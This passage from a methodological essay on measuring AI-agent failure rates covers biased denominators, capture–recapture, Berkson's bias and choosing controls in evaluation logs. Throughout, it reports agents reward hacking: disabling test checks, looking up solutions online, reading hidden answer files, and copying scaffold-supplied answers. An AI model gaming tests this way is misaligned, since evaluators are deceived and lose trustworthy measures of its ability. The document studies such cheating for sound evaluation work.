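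Most of these would probably be less serious than the ones METR already had. In 24 of the 27, the agent only ignored an instruction. The other three were labeled as bypassing a task's constraints, a category that includes tampering with the scoring. At that rate, the unreviewed runs would contain about 23 cases of bypassing constraints, compared with 73 already in the dataset.

All these projections are rough, because only four of the 8,229 unreviewed runs came from Opus 4 or Sonnet 4. Most came from older models, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may misbehave at different rates. The errors matter little for testing monitors, because METR tests monitors only on reviewed runs. But anyone who treats all the unreviewed runs as clean could miss most of the natural cases in the dataset.

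### Dividing confirmed cases by every run searched

A researcher can avoid inflating the rate by having people confirm each hit and dividing the number of confirmed cases by the total number of runs searched. If the reviewers remove all false alarms, the result is p·s1, which can't be higher than p. In the invented corpus, the keyword search would give 0.5% and the judge 1.6%, both below the true 2%.

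Hamin and Edelman used this approach in late 2025 at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They used an AI transcript-analysis tool to search the centre's logs of past AI model evaluations, and reported how often an agent had solved a task by cheating.

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of logs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity puzzles) | Finding the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
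| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gaming the tests, for example by disabling a check | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software vulnerabilities) | Crashing the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

People checked every success in the table, but the tool may have missed others, so CAISI advises against treating its figures as absolute claims about any model. The centre had collected the logs for other purposes, and the benchmarks differ in which models ran and how often. The averages also hide large differences. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 tasks once, and o4-mini produced all five solutions that gamed the tests, or 1.0% of its runs. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several contained a loophole that more than one model used.

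The table also leaves out unsuccessful cheating, which CAISI found to be much more common. All 14 models in one of its Cybench analyses tried to guess the answer on at least one task, and no guess succeeded. MALT labels attempts whether or not they succeed, so its counts measure something different from CAISI's percentages.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) removes most of the doubt about false alarms by planting opportunities to cheat in 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and detecting when an agent reads the tests or a hidden solution. Every detection is genuine, but an agent can still cheat in ways nobody planted, so the measured cheating rates are lower bounds too.

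### Searches that adapt as they go

The searches described so far apply roughly the same rule to every run. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, presents Meerkat, a system that chooses where to look next based on what it has already found. The user describes a violation in ordinary language. Meerkat clusters similar trajectories, and an AI agent surveys the clusters, skips those that look harmless and examines the suspicious ones more closely. It gives each trajectory a score for how likely it is to be part of a violation.

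Some violations are visible only across several trajectories. For example, a user might ask for a file-encryption script in one conversation and a ransom note in another. Neither request would look alarming alone, so a monitor that reads one trajectory at a time is unlikely to catch the violation.

Stein and colleagues used Meerkat to audit public logs of 364 passing runs by ForgeCode, then the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They confirmed nine runs (2.5%) in which the scaffold had supplied the answer. In four of these, the agent copied an answer from an instruction file and then checked its work against the same file. Of the 364 runs, 110 (30%) mentioned the file or "project guidelines". Many of these mentions appear to concern ordinary advice, such as how to install software, so the true share of runs in which the scaffold supplied the answer could lie anywhere between 2.5% and 30%. In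 a rougher test, the researchers replaced the results of all runs that mentioned the file with those of another scaffold using the same model, and ForgeCode's pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%.

Estimating a failure rate from the cases Meerkat finds would require each run's inclusion probability, which the method does not provide. The agent is likely to catch a case that resembles one it has already found, but it may not read an isolated case in a cluster that looks harmless. The probability also depends on the model and its budget. On one difficult set of logs, GPT-5.4 ranked the violating trajectories better than chance in one of ten attempts at low reasoning effort and in five of ten at the highest. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found both tasks with confirmed cheating, GPT-5.4 found one, and GPT-5.4-mini found neither.

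Meerkat's scores don't solve this, because they estimate whether a trajectory is part of a violation, not how likely the search was to find it. Running the search many times would show how often it finds each known case, but would give no information about cases it never finds.

Stein and colleagues also audited 464 successful Cybench runs and found cheating in 16, or 3.4%. They describe this as about four times more prevalent than earlier work had estimated. Their comparison table lists 16 instances against the four that CAISI found, so "four times" is a ratio of counts. The ratio of the rates, 3.4% to CAISI's 0.3%, is about 11, but it is no better a comparison because CAISI divided by all its logs, including failed runs, and the two sets of logs cover different models.

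An appendix lists 36 runs that looked up a solution. This appears to be the total before manual sorting, which separated out 11 runs that tried to cheat but solved the task legitimately and nine that had done nothing wrong. That leaves 16 runs (3.4%), or 27 (5.8%) if those attempts are counted. Stein and colleagues say that the limitations of their Terminal-Bench audit "argue against overclaiming prevalence", and the same caution seems right for Cybench.

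### One suite's rate quoted for every run

Even a rate with a proper denominator can mislead when people repeat it without saying which tasks it covers. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench and 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's two main suites. Writers who later cite this result often give only the first figure and say that METR found reward hacking in 30% of evaluation runs.

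The overall rate depends on the share of runs that came from each suite. If half had come from each, the combined rate would be about 16%. If nine in ten had come from HCAST, it would be under 4%. METR's later study of GPT-5 combined the suites and found 18 reward hacks in 789 runs, or 2.3%, according to *EvilGenie* (2025), another reward-hacking benchmark. Much of the difference between this rate and the "30%" for o3 could come from the HCAST runs, so the two figures don't show that GPT-5 cheated about 13 times less often.

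The rate also varies among tasks in the same suite. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer ran o3 ten times on a RE-Bench task about speeding up model training, and a language-model judge detected reward hacking in every run. Adding more context to the instructions reduced this to three runs in ten. The 100% detected rate is specific to that task and the original prompt, and is far higher than o3's rate on HCAST.

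Some of the gap between the suites may reflect how easily people can spot reward hacking. RE-Bench tasks produce numerical scores, so an impossibly good result stands out, while a pass on a pass-or-fail task looks the same whether or not the agent cheated. Agents on RE-Bench can also often see how their work will be scored, which gives them more opportunity to cheat. For reasons like these, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of reward hacking state the unit counted, the number of independent runs, how reviewers decided what was a hack, and whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code.

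### ShellBench, a log with a full denominator

A benchmark can avoid the search problem by checking every run for safety. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday assistant tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort in each of five scaffolds. One model did not run in one of the scaffolds, so there were 53,100 runs in total.

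For 90 of the tasks, a language-model judge marked each run against a list of criteria. Some criteria concern correctness and others safety, such as not revealing a private calendar entry. Of all runs, 8,340 (15.7%) failed at least one safety criterion.

| | Failed a safety criterion | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed on correctness | 5,751 | 26,948 | 21.3% |
| Met every correctness criterion | 2,589 | 26,151 | 9.9% |
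| All runs | 8,340 | 53,100 | 15.7% |

(One run falls in neither of the first two rows because the judge couldn't settle it.)

The full table shows that a researcher who read only the runs that failed on correctness would have put the safety failure rate at 21.3% and missed 31% of the cases. A run passes ShellBench overall only if it meets every criterion, including those for safety, so reading all the runs that didn't pass would have turned up all 8,340 recorded cases. However, they would have made up 28% of the runs read.

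The 15.7% is calculated over all runs, but it may still overstate the rate of unsafe actions. In 711 runs, the agent left no files and failed every criterion of its task. If all of these counted as safety failures, removing them would lower the overall rate to 14.6% and the rate among incorrect runs to 19.2%. The effect would be larger for some models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, whose rate would fall from 20.6% to 15.8%.

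Tasks without safety criteria instead lower the rate, because every run on them counts as safe. The ten tasks that use code tests instead of a judge may be the only ones without such criteria. If so, the rate on the other 90 tasks is 17.5%.

Some safety criteria also penalise incomplete answers. In the part of the benchmark chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan that covers a child's school pickup, and 79.5% of runs failed it. An agent that didn't mention the pickup would fail even if it had taken no harmful action. Koc and colleagues say that an agent can fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that part just by not mentioning the relevant issue.

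The judge's accuracy is harder to assess. Human annotators agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked, which suggests that many recorded failures are false alarms. They overturned only 3 of the 84 safety passes they checked, but agents pass about 94% of individual safety criteria, so there could be roughly as many missed failures as false alarms. Both samples are too small to show which error is more common.

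The number of runs in ShellBench is known, but its measure of harm is imperfect. Its 15.7% is best read as the share of runs that the judge marked as failing at least one safety criterion. Comparisons within the log are probably more reliable than this overall rate. Incorrect runs still fail on safety about twice as often as correct ones when runs without files are excluded.

### Estimating the cases that nobody found

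Most logs don't include a safety grade for every run, but comparing two imperfect searches of the same log can sometimes let us estimate how many cases both missed. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from wildlife biology. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and returns them to the lake. If a quarter of the next catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists do the same with two lists of patients, such as hospital records and death certificates.

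In the invented corpus, the keyword search finds 50 unsafe runs, the judge finds 160, and 40 are on both lists. The keyword search therefore found 40 of the judge's 160 cases, or 25%. If it also found 25% of all the cases, then its 50 cases imply a total of 200. In general,

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists

which here is 50 × 160 ÷ 40 = 200. The two searches found 170 different cases between them, so the estimate says that they missed 30. Both figures are correct in this corpus.

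The estimate depends on both searches covering the same runs and on people removing the false alarms first. If the judge's list still contained 40 harmless runs that the keyword search hadn't flagged, the estimate would rise to 250.

The assumption most likely to fail is independence, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to be on the second. Obvious failures tend to be easy for every method. Suppose half of the 200 unsafe runs are obvious and half are subtle:

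| | Actual cases | Keyword search finds | Judge finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 45 | 100 | 45 |
| Subtle | 100 | 5 | 60 | 3 |
| All | 200 | 50 | 160 | 48 |

Each search finds as many cases as before, but the overlap rises from 40 to 48 and the estimated total falls to 167. The two lists now contain 162 different cases, so the researcher would think that only about five were missing. In fact, 38 are missing, and all of them are subtle.

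Estimating the two groups separately fixes the problem in this example. The obvious cases give 45 × 100 ÷ 45 = 100, and the subtle ones give 5 × 60 ÷ 3 = 100. In a real log, nobody knows in advance which groups to use. The estimate for the subtle cases also depends on only three shared cases, and a fourth would reduce it from 100 to 75.

Searches can also overlap less than they would if they were independent. A keyword search might mostly catch agents that talk about cheating, while a check for anomalous scores catches those that cheat successfully without mentioning it. An overlap of 32 in the original example would give an estimate of 250, which is too high. METR's monitors missed a few obvious reward hacks that it found by other means, which is some evidence that different methods catch different cases. A dataset like MALT would be more useful for these estimates if it recorded every method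 that found each run.

The surest way to make two lists independent is to draw one of them at random. Suppose a careful reader checks 1,000 randomly chosen runs from the invented corpus and finds 20 unsafe ones, five of which are among the 50 that the keyword search found. Capture–recapture gives 50 × 20 ÷ 5 = 200, the correct total. But the random sample alone is enough to estimate the rate, since 20 in 1,000 is 2%.

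## Berkson's bias: false associations among selected runs

Searching for failures can also change how two features of a run appear to be related. Suppose a researcher uses a mined set to test whether agents take more unsafe actions when their tools malfunction. If malfunctions and unsafe actions each make a run more likely to enter the set, the two will usually look related there even if they are unrelated in the full log. Epidemiologists call this Berkson's bias, after Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician who described it in hospital records.

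### Berkson's hospital argument

*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) starts from a difference between laboratory and hospital research. A laboratory researcher divides healthy animals into two groups and then treats one group. Hospital patients already have their diseases when a study begins, and they are in the study only because a hospital admitted them. Both kinds of research produce the same kind of four-cell table, so their results are easy to interpret in the same way.

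His example was a supposed link between diabetes and cholecystitis (gallbladder inflammation). Either disease can bring a person to hospital, and a person with both has two reasons to go. The mix of diseases among hospital patients therefore depends partly on admission rates, and the two can appear related there even when they are unrelated in the general population.

*The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) adapts two of Berkson's tables. Both describe a hypothetical population of 10 million in which 3% of people have cholecystitis, whether or not they have diabetes, so the true odds ratio between the two diseases is 1.

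| | First set of admission rates | Second set of admission rates |
|---|---|---|
| Neither disease | 0.41% | 0.5% |
| Diabetes only | 0.56% | 5.5% |
| Cholecystitis only | 0.45% | 3.0% |
| Both diseases | 0.93% | 10.2% |
| Odds ratio among patients | 1.5 | 0.31 |

With the first set of rates, 4.9% of diabetic patients have cholecystitis, compared with 3.3% of other patients. With the second set, the figures are 5.4% and 15.7%, so diabetes seems to protect against cholecystitis. Both diseases raise the chance of admission under both sets of rates, but the bias runs in opposite directions.

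### Tests on real patients

Berkson's figures were hypothetical, and for about 30 years nobody showed the bias in real data. Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues then did so in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, using household surveys that had asked people about both their illnesses and their use of health services. They could then compare the whole sample with the people in it who had been in hospital. Sackett's *Bias in Analytic Research* (1979) gives two of the results, from 2,784 people, 257 of whom had been in hospital in the previous six months.

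| Pair of conditions | Odds ratio, everyone | Odds ratio, hospital patients | People with both who had been in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory disease, and disease of the bones and organs of movement | 1.06 | 4.06 | 5 of 17 |
| Allergic or metabolic disease, and fatigue | 1.89 | 0.37 | 1 of 13 |

These results rest on very few people. If one more person with both allergic or metabolic disease and fatigue had been in hospital, 0.37 would have become about 0.73. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.37 is 0.05 to 2.8, which includes the population figure of 1.89. The respiratory result is stronger, since its interval of about 1.3 to 12 excludes 1.06. Sackett picked both pairs as examples from a larger analysis, so they show that the bias can occur but not how large it usually is.

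Krumkamp, Kreuels and colleagues ran a more recent test in *Association Between Malaria and Invasive Nontyphoidal Salmonella Infection in a Hospital Study*. Some hospital studies had found fewer serious salmonella infections among children with malaria, despite growing evidence that the two diseases occur together, and they suspected Berkson's bias was the reason. According to Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias*, the odds ratio was 0.4 when they compared children who had salmonella with children without a bacterial infection, and 1.9 when the comparison group had other bacterial infections. Malaria brings children to hospital, so it was presumably very common in the group without a bacterial infection. The reversal shows how much the choice of controls matters, but without a population figure we can't tell which odds ratio is closer to the truth.

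### The selection factor

We can calculate the size of the bias by sorting the runs in a log into four groups: those with both traits, X and Y, those with only X, those with only Y, and those with neither. Each group has its own probability of selection.

| | Runs in the log | Probability of selection | Expected number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | a | s11 | a·s11 |
| X only | b | s10 | b·s10 |
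| Y only | c | s01 | c·s01 |
| Neither | d | s00 | d·s00 |

The odds ratio in the full log is (a·d) ÷ (b·c). Putting the selected numbers in place of a, b, c and d gives

odds ratio among selected runs = true odds ratio × (s11·s00) ÷ (s10·s01)

The last part, the selection factor, depends only on the four selection probabilities, so it is the same for common and rare traits.

The selection factor also applies when the traits really are related. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* has an invented example in which hospital patients die less often than other patients, with an odds ratio of 0.375. The selection factor for the outbreak database is 0.88, so the odds ratio in the database is 0.33. The ratio of the two death rates moves in the other direction, from 0.75 to 0.81. The formula is exact only for odds ratios, so other measures need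 their own calculation.

There is no bias when the factor is 1, which happens when the two traits' effects on selection multiply. For example, if X alone makes selection three times as likely and Y alone makes it twice as likely, a run with both must be six times as likely to be selected as a run with neither.

The simplest way to meet this condition is for one trait to have no effect on selection. Kraus's 1954 paper, *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic*, used this to defend hospital studies of smoking and lung cancer. He imagined a population in which 60% of people smoke and smoking is unrelated to lung cancer. Hospitals hold half of the people with lung cancer but only 0.5% of everyone else. As long as smoking does not itself affect admission, 60% of patients with lung cancer and 60% of other patients will be smokers, so no false link appears.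 The case–control sample from the invented corpus also kept its odds ratio because whether a run had failed its task did not affect its selection.

Effects also multiply when a run has to pass two separate filters, each of which depends on one trait. Suppose tool faults crash half of the runs in which they occur, keeping those runs out of the log, and a later search selects unsafe runs regardless of tool faults. The factor is still 1. But if either a tool fault or an unsafe action is enough for a run to be included, and these two routes work independently, the factor falls below 1, because a run already included by one route can't become more likely to be included through the other.

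The factor can also exceed 1. If a reviewer keeps 1% of runs with neither of two unrelated warning signs, 5% of runs with exactly one and 50% of runs with both, the signs will have an odds ratio of 2 among the runs kept.

Researchers often fit a regression with many features, such as run length, model and number of tool calls. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) extends the result to this case. The bias in a feature's coefficient depends on whether the combined effect of that feature and the outcome on selection differs from the product of their separate effects. Joint effects between two features don't matter, so researchers don't need to check for them.

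### Tool faults in the invented corpus

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 runs in the invented corpus contain a tool fault, such as a search tool that returns an error. Tool faults are unrelated to unsafe actions, so 20 of these 1,000 runs are unsafe, the same 2% rate as in the other runs.

A researcher builds a dataset by selecting runs from the log. An unsafe action gets a run selected with a probability of 50%, a tool fault with 20%, and other causes with 1%, all independently. A run with both an unsafe action and a tool fault is left out only if all three fail to get it selected, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.99, or 39.6%.

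| | Runs in the log | Probability of selection | Expected number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action and tool fault | 20 | 60.4% | 12.1 |
| Unsafe action only | 180 | 50.5% | 90.9 |
| Tool fault only | 980 | 20.8% | 203.8 |
| Neither | 8,820 | 1.0% | 88.2 |

The selection factor is (0.604 × 0.01) ÷ (0.505 × 0.208), or about 0.06. Since the true odds ratio is 1, the odds ratio in the dataset is also about 0.06. About 6% of the selected runs with a tool fault are unsafe, compared with 51% of those without one.

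The negative association between tool faults and unsafe actions in this dataset comes entirely from selection. The search left out 99% of the runs with neither a fault nor an unsafe action, so most of the fault-free runs in the dataset are there because of an unsafe action. A reader who overlooked this would conclude that tool faults protect against unsafe actions, and could easily find an explanation, such as agents becoming more careful after seeing an error message. A log ten times as large would give the same odds ratio with a narrower confidence interval, which would make the false result look more reliable.

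### Colliders

A causal diagram can show this problem before any calculation. It has an arrow from each cause to its effect, and a variable with two arrows pointing into it is called a collider. Selecting on a collider usually creates an association between its causes.

Nguyen and colleagues borrow an example about a party where half of the 100 guests ate tainted sandwiches. The flu rate was 10% both among those who ate them and among those who didn't. In the simplest version, eating the sandwiches or having the flu always causes a fever. Among the guests with a fever, everyone who didn't eat the sandwiches must have had the flu, but only 10% of those who ate them did. Fever is the collider, as entry into the dataset is in the tool-fault example.

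Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, argue that this structure underlies many biases that epidemiologists had treated separately, including some caused by patients dropping out of a study. In their account, a trait doesn't have to affect selection itself if one of its causes does. Suppose a researcher selects runs that timed out, without looking at tool errors. If an unreliable server causes both timeouts and tool errors, and unsafe actions also tend to end in timeouts, tool errors and unsafe actions can still become linked among the selected runs. Selecting on a consequence of a collider has a similar effect, so if developers publish mostly the runs that passed, any two causes of passing can become linked in the public log.

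### Studying only failed runs

Failure is a collider for the factors that make a run more likely to fail, so studying only failed runs can introduce Berkson's bias.

In the invented corpus, 60% of unsafe runs failed. Suppose 70% of runs with a tool fault failed, and that tool faults and unsafe actions cause failure independently.

| | Unsafe share, with tool fault | Unsafe share, without tool fault | Odds ratio |
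|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 16 of 700 (2.3%) | 104 of 3,300 (3.2%) | 0.72 |
| Passed runs | 4 of 300 (1.3%) | 76 of 5,700 (1.3%) | 1.00 |
| All runs | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 180 of 9,000 (2.0%) | 1.00 |

Tool faults seem mildly protective among failed runs, but not among passed runs or in the full log. The passed runs don't show the bias because a run must survive both hazards to pass, so their effects on the chance of passing multiply. Selecting runs by outcome can therefore bias an association in one group and not the other, though passed runs aren't free of this bias for every pair of traits.

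The same problem affects comparisons between models. Zhao and colleagues ran every model on the same tasks, apart from some missing runs, so a model's ability was almost unrelated to the difficulty of its tasks. But they compared the models' root causes of failure using failed runs, where ability and difficulty are related. Suppose a strong model fails 10% of its runs on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, while a weak model fails 50% and 90%. If each model has equal numbers of easy and hard runs, hard tasks account for 86% of the strong model's failures and 64% of the weak model's. If hard tasks tend to produce different errors from easy ones, the models will seem to have different weaknesses even if they make the same errors when they fail the same tasks.

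This bias complicates explanations of the differences between models, but it doesn't undermine the descriptive findings. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by the seventh step, and that remains true of those runs regardless of why they failed.

### Studying only solved runs

Auditors looking for cheating usually read only the runs that passed. Skill and cheating can each lead an agent to pass, so passing is a collider for the two.

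Suppose a strong agent and a weak agent each make 1,000 runs and try to cheat in 10% of them. Cheating works 90% of the time for both. Of the remaining runs, the strong agent passes 80% and the weak agent 20%.

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating among all runs | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Cheating among passed runs | 90 of 810 (11%) | 90 of 270 (33%) |
| Cheating among failed runs | 10 of 190 (5%) | 10 of 730 (1%) |

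The weak and strong agents are equally inclined to cheat. Someone who audited only the passed runs would conclude that the weak agent cheats three times as often, while someone who audited only the failed runs would conclude that the strong agent cheats about four times as often.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) encountered a version of this problem in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, an audit of 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, they confirmed cheating on 36 of the 49 tasks they counted for Anthropic's Fable 5 (73%), but on only 4 of 36 for its successor, Fable 5.1 (11%). They point out that a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from the denominator. Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of the 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 no longer passed.

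To check how much this mattered, they recalculated Fable 5's rate using only the 36 tasks that both models had passed. It fell to 67%, so the change in tasks explains about 7 of the 62 points. Even if Fable 5.1 had tried to cheat on all 13 tasks it failed, its rate would have been only 17 of 49, or 35%. The drop in cheating on these tasks is therefore real, although some of it could come from differences in settings between runs.

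Selection probably can't explain the earlier rise either, from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5 on the same benchmark. If Fable 5 is also better at solving tasks honestly, selecting only passing runs should have made its cheating look less common.

*BenchShield* notes that benchmarks disagree about whether a failed attempt to exploit a task counts as reward hacking. Counting only successful attempts introduces the same selection, even if someone reads every run.

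Studies avoid the problem by recording cheating and success separately for every run. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, used a language-model judge to help score all 1,300 runs for signs of cheating, whether or not they passed. A first step towards an exploit, such as reading a solution file, scores about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass in the submitted work scores at least 0.85. Readers can therefore also see the attempts to cheat that failed.

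*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also records hacking and winning separately, in text-based games. One of its measures is an agent's win rate in the games where it did not hack. This measure is useful but has its own selection problem. If an agent hacks mainly when it is losing, the remaining games are mostly ones that were going well, and the win rate will overstate the agent's ability to win without hacking.

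### Confounding and errors in prevalence

Berkson's bias is easy to mistake for confounding, in which a third factor causes both traits. For example, hard tasks might lead to more tool faults, because agents make more calls, and also to more unsafe actions. Tool faults and unsafe actions would then be related in the full log even if neither caused the other. A researcher can remove this link by comparing runs on tasks of similar difficulty.

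Controlling for more variables, the usual remedy for confounding, can make Berkson's bias worse. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that failing to control for a confounder can cause bias, but so can controlling for a collider. A researcher with the complete log might control for whether each run passed, thinking this makes the comparison fairer. In the corpus, that would replace a correct odds ratio of 1 with a mixture of the 0.72 from failed runs and the 1.00 from passed runs. Task difficulty is usually safe to control for because it is fixed before the run starts, but controlling for the grade is often unsafe because it comes afterwards.

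Selection can also bias the estimated prevalence of a single trait, which is a different error from a false association between two traits. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) tested this on people's ratings of AI responses by making responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as others. Because the sample contained too many unhappy users, estimates of average satisfaction were moderately wrong, and the error persisted as the sample grew. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

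The errors in a sample's prevalence and odds ratio can differ greatly in size. Half the runs in the case–control sample are unsafe, so its prevalence is wrong, but its odds ratio is right. In the tool-fault dataset, 26% of runs are unsafe, which is closer to the truth, but the odds ratio is wrong by a factor of 17. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue that selection can have a substantial effect on associations. They write that researchers generally accept that selection distorts prevalence but often assume that it has little effect on associations.

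### How large the bias is likely to be

Some epidemiologists have thought concern about Berkson's bias exaggerated. Kraus complained in 1954 of an "oversuspiciousness" towards hospital data. Walter (1980), in *Berkson's bias and its control in epidemiologic studies*, showed that the bias may be negligible if a risk factor does not directly cause hospitalisation. According to a reading list from the Society for Epidemiologic Research (2017), the field long assumed that collider bias was fairly weak, until a paper proposed that this bias had reversed the sign of an association that had puzzled researchers for decades.

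The selection factor makes it possible to test the objection for a particular dataset. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* does this with a web tool that varies the selection probabilities. It takes a report that smokers were less likely to catch COVID-19 and shows that selection could produce a large association of this kind even if smoking had no effect. The same exercise on the tool-fault example gives these results:

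| Selected because of an unsafe action | Selected because of a tool fault | Selected for other causes | Selection factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1% | 0.06 |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.91 |

The bias shrinks when many runs are selected for other reasons, and when either trait has little effect on selection. If a run with both traits is at least as likely to be selected as a run with only one, the factor by which selection multiplies the odds ratio can't be lower than either s00 ÷ s01 or s00 ÷ s10. For example, if a tool fault at most doubles a run's chance of selection, the odds ratio can't fall by more than half, however strongly the search favours unsafe actions.

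So the objection is reasonable for some studies of agent logs and wrong for others. More than a third of the corpus's runs fail even without a tool fault or an unsafe action, which is why the odds ratio among failed runs was 0.72 and not far lower. The bias is largest when a set includes very few ordinary runs, as is usually true of mined sets. In such a set, an odds ratio of 0.5 or 2 between two things the search looked for is weak evidence of a real link.

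Berkson doubted that anyone could correct the bias without collecting "data which would themselves answer the primary question". For a hospital study, that meant surveying the surrounding population, which is slow and expensive. Researchers who study agents can often get the missing data more easily, because the runs that a search left out may still be in the log. Tool faults usually leave error codes that a script can count in every run, and some benchmarks, such as the one by Koc and colleagues, also have a safety result for every run.

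## Choosing the runs that failures are compared with

A researcher can't learn what makes failure more likely from failures alone. If the runs that a search left out are still in the log, the researcher has to choose which of them to compare with the failures. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of early warnings for agents, AI reviewers examined 500 failed runs from four benchmarks and noted which of five problem patterns each contained. Three of the patterns appeared together in 78 runs, or about 16%. That combination would be a useful warning sign only if it were rarer in runs that passed, which the reviewers didn't examine.

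Controls show how common a feature is in the population of runs that produced the cases, so they should resemble that population as a whole. They can include runs in which something went wrong.

### Long runs in the invented corpus

Suppose 3,000 of the invented corpus's 10,000 runs are long, and 1,800 of these failed their task and 1,200 passed. Half of the 200 unsafe runs are long. An unsafe action therefore occurs in 3.33% of long runs (100 of 3,000) and 1.43% of short ones (100 of 7,000), so the risk ratio of long to short runs is 2.33.

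A researcher who has found the 200 unsafe runs can get the same figure from controls. Among the unsafe runs, the odds of being long are 100 ÷ 100, or 1. Among all runs, they are 3,000 ÷ 7,000, or about 0.43, and 1 ÷ 0.43 is again 2.33. A random sample of a few hundred runs would have roughly the same odds as the whole log, so it could stand in for the other thousands. The result depends heavily on where the controls come from:

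| Source of controls | Long | Short | Odds of being long | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 3,000 | 7,000 | 0.43 | 2.33 |
| Safe runs | 2,900 | 6,900 | 0.42 | 2.38 |
| Passed runs only | 1,200 | 4,800 | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Failed runs only | 1,800 | 2,200 | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The unsafe runs are the same in every row. Long runs fail more often than short ones (60% against 31%), so they are underrepresented among passed runs and overrepresented among failed ones. A researcher might easily make either mistake, by treating passed runs as the "healthy" group or by using failed runs because the project had already collected them. Adding more controls of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

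*Selection bias*, a study of revaccination against tuberculosis, recommends two control groups when researchers don't know which one represents the population the cases came from. Here, the gap between 1.22 and 4.00 would at least reveal a problem.

### The study base

The standard guidance on choosing controls comes from a three-part series in epidemiology. Its first paper, *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. I. Principles* (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992), sets out three principles for making cases and controls comparable, and a fourth about cost.

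Under the study base principle, cases and controls should come from the same base, which is the set of people who would have become cases in the study if they had developed the disease. Similarly, a logged run belongs to the base if the researcher would have counted an unsafe action had the run contained one. Terminal-Bench's cheating judge reads only passing runs, so failed runs don't belong among the controls for the cheating it finds. The 200 unsafe runs in the invented corpus came from a search of every run, so both passing and failed runs belong among their controls.

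Wacholder and colleagues also distinguish between primary and secondary bases, following the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen. With a primary base, the researcher defines the population first, such as all 10,000 runs in a log, and the main difficulty is finding every case in it. With a secondary base, the researcher starts from the cases and works out which population they came from. If the cases are failures that users reported on a forum, the base consists of the runs that users would have reported if they had failed, and nobody has a list of those runs. The paper's medical example is male infertility, which doctors usually discover only in men who are trying to have children and seek help. If the controls include men who would never seek help, anything linked to visiting a doctor could look like a cause of infertility.

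Researchers can narrow the base as long as they apply the same rule to cases and controls. Suppose 70 of the 100 long unsafe runs and 50 of the 100 short ones failed their task. A study that drew both cases and controls from failed runs would find unsafe actions in 3.9% of failed long runs (70 of 1,800) and 2.3% of failed short ones (50 of 2,200), a ratio of 1.71. That ratio is correct for failed runs, although Berkson's bias may make it a poor guide to causes. The 1.22 in the table doesn't describe any population, because it compares all unsafe runs, whether or not they failed, with controls that all failed.

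The deconfounding principle is that other causes of the outcome should not distort the comparison. In agent logs, the most obvious other cause is the task.

Under the comparable accuracy principle, researchers should measure the feature they are studying equally well in cases and controls. Suppose the feature is whether the agent expressed doubt about its instructions. Someone who reads the unsafe runs line by line and skims the rest will probably find more doubt in the unsafe runs, even if there is no real difference. Comparing METR's confirmed cases with MALT's unreviewed "benign" runs would carry the same risk. A reader who doesn't know which runs are the cases is less likely to make this mistake.

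Equal accuracy in cases and controls doesn't always bring the estimate closer to the truth. In a hypothetical example from Wacholder and colleagues, the true odds ratio is 6. Misclassifying the feature in 20% of the cases lowers the estimate to 3.2, and misclassifying it in 20% of the controls as well lowers it to 2.7. The principle of equal accuracy exists because unequal errors can create an association where there is none. With the same controls and no true association, the errors in the cases alone would give an odds ratio of about 1.18.

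The efficiency principle is to learn as much as possible for a fixed amount of time and money. It often conflicts with the others, and Wacholder and colleagues warn against using their principles as a pass-or-fail test of a study.

### Safe runs or all runs

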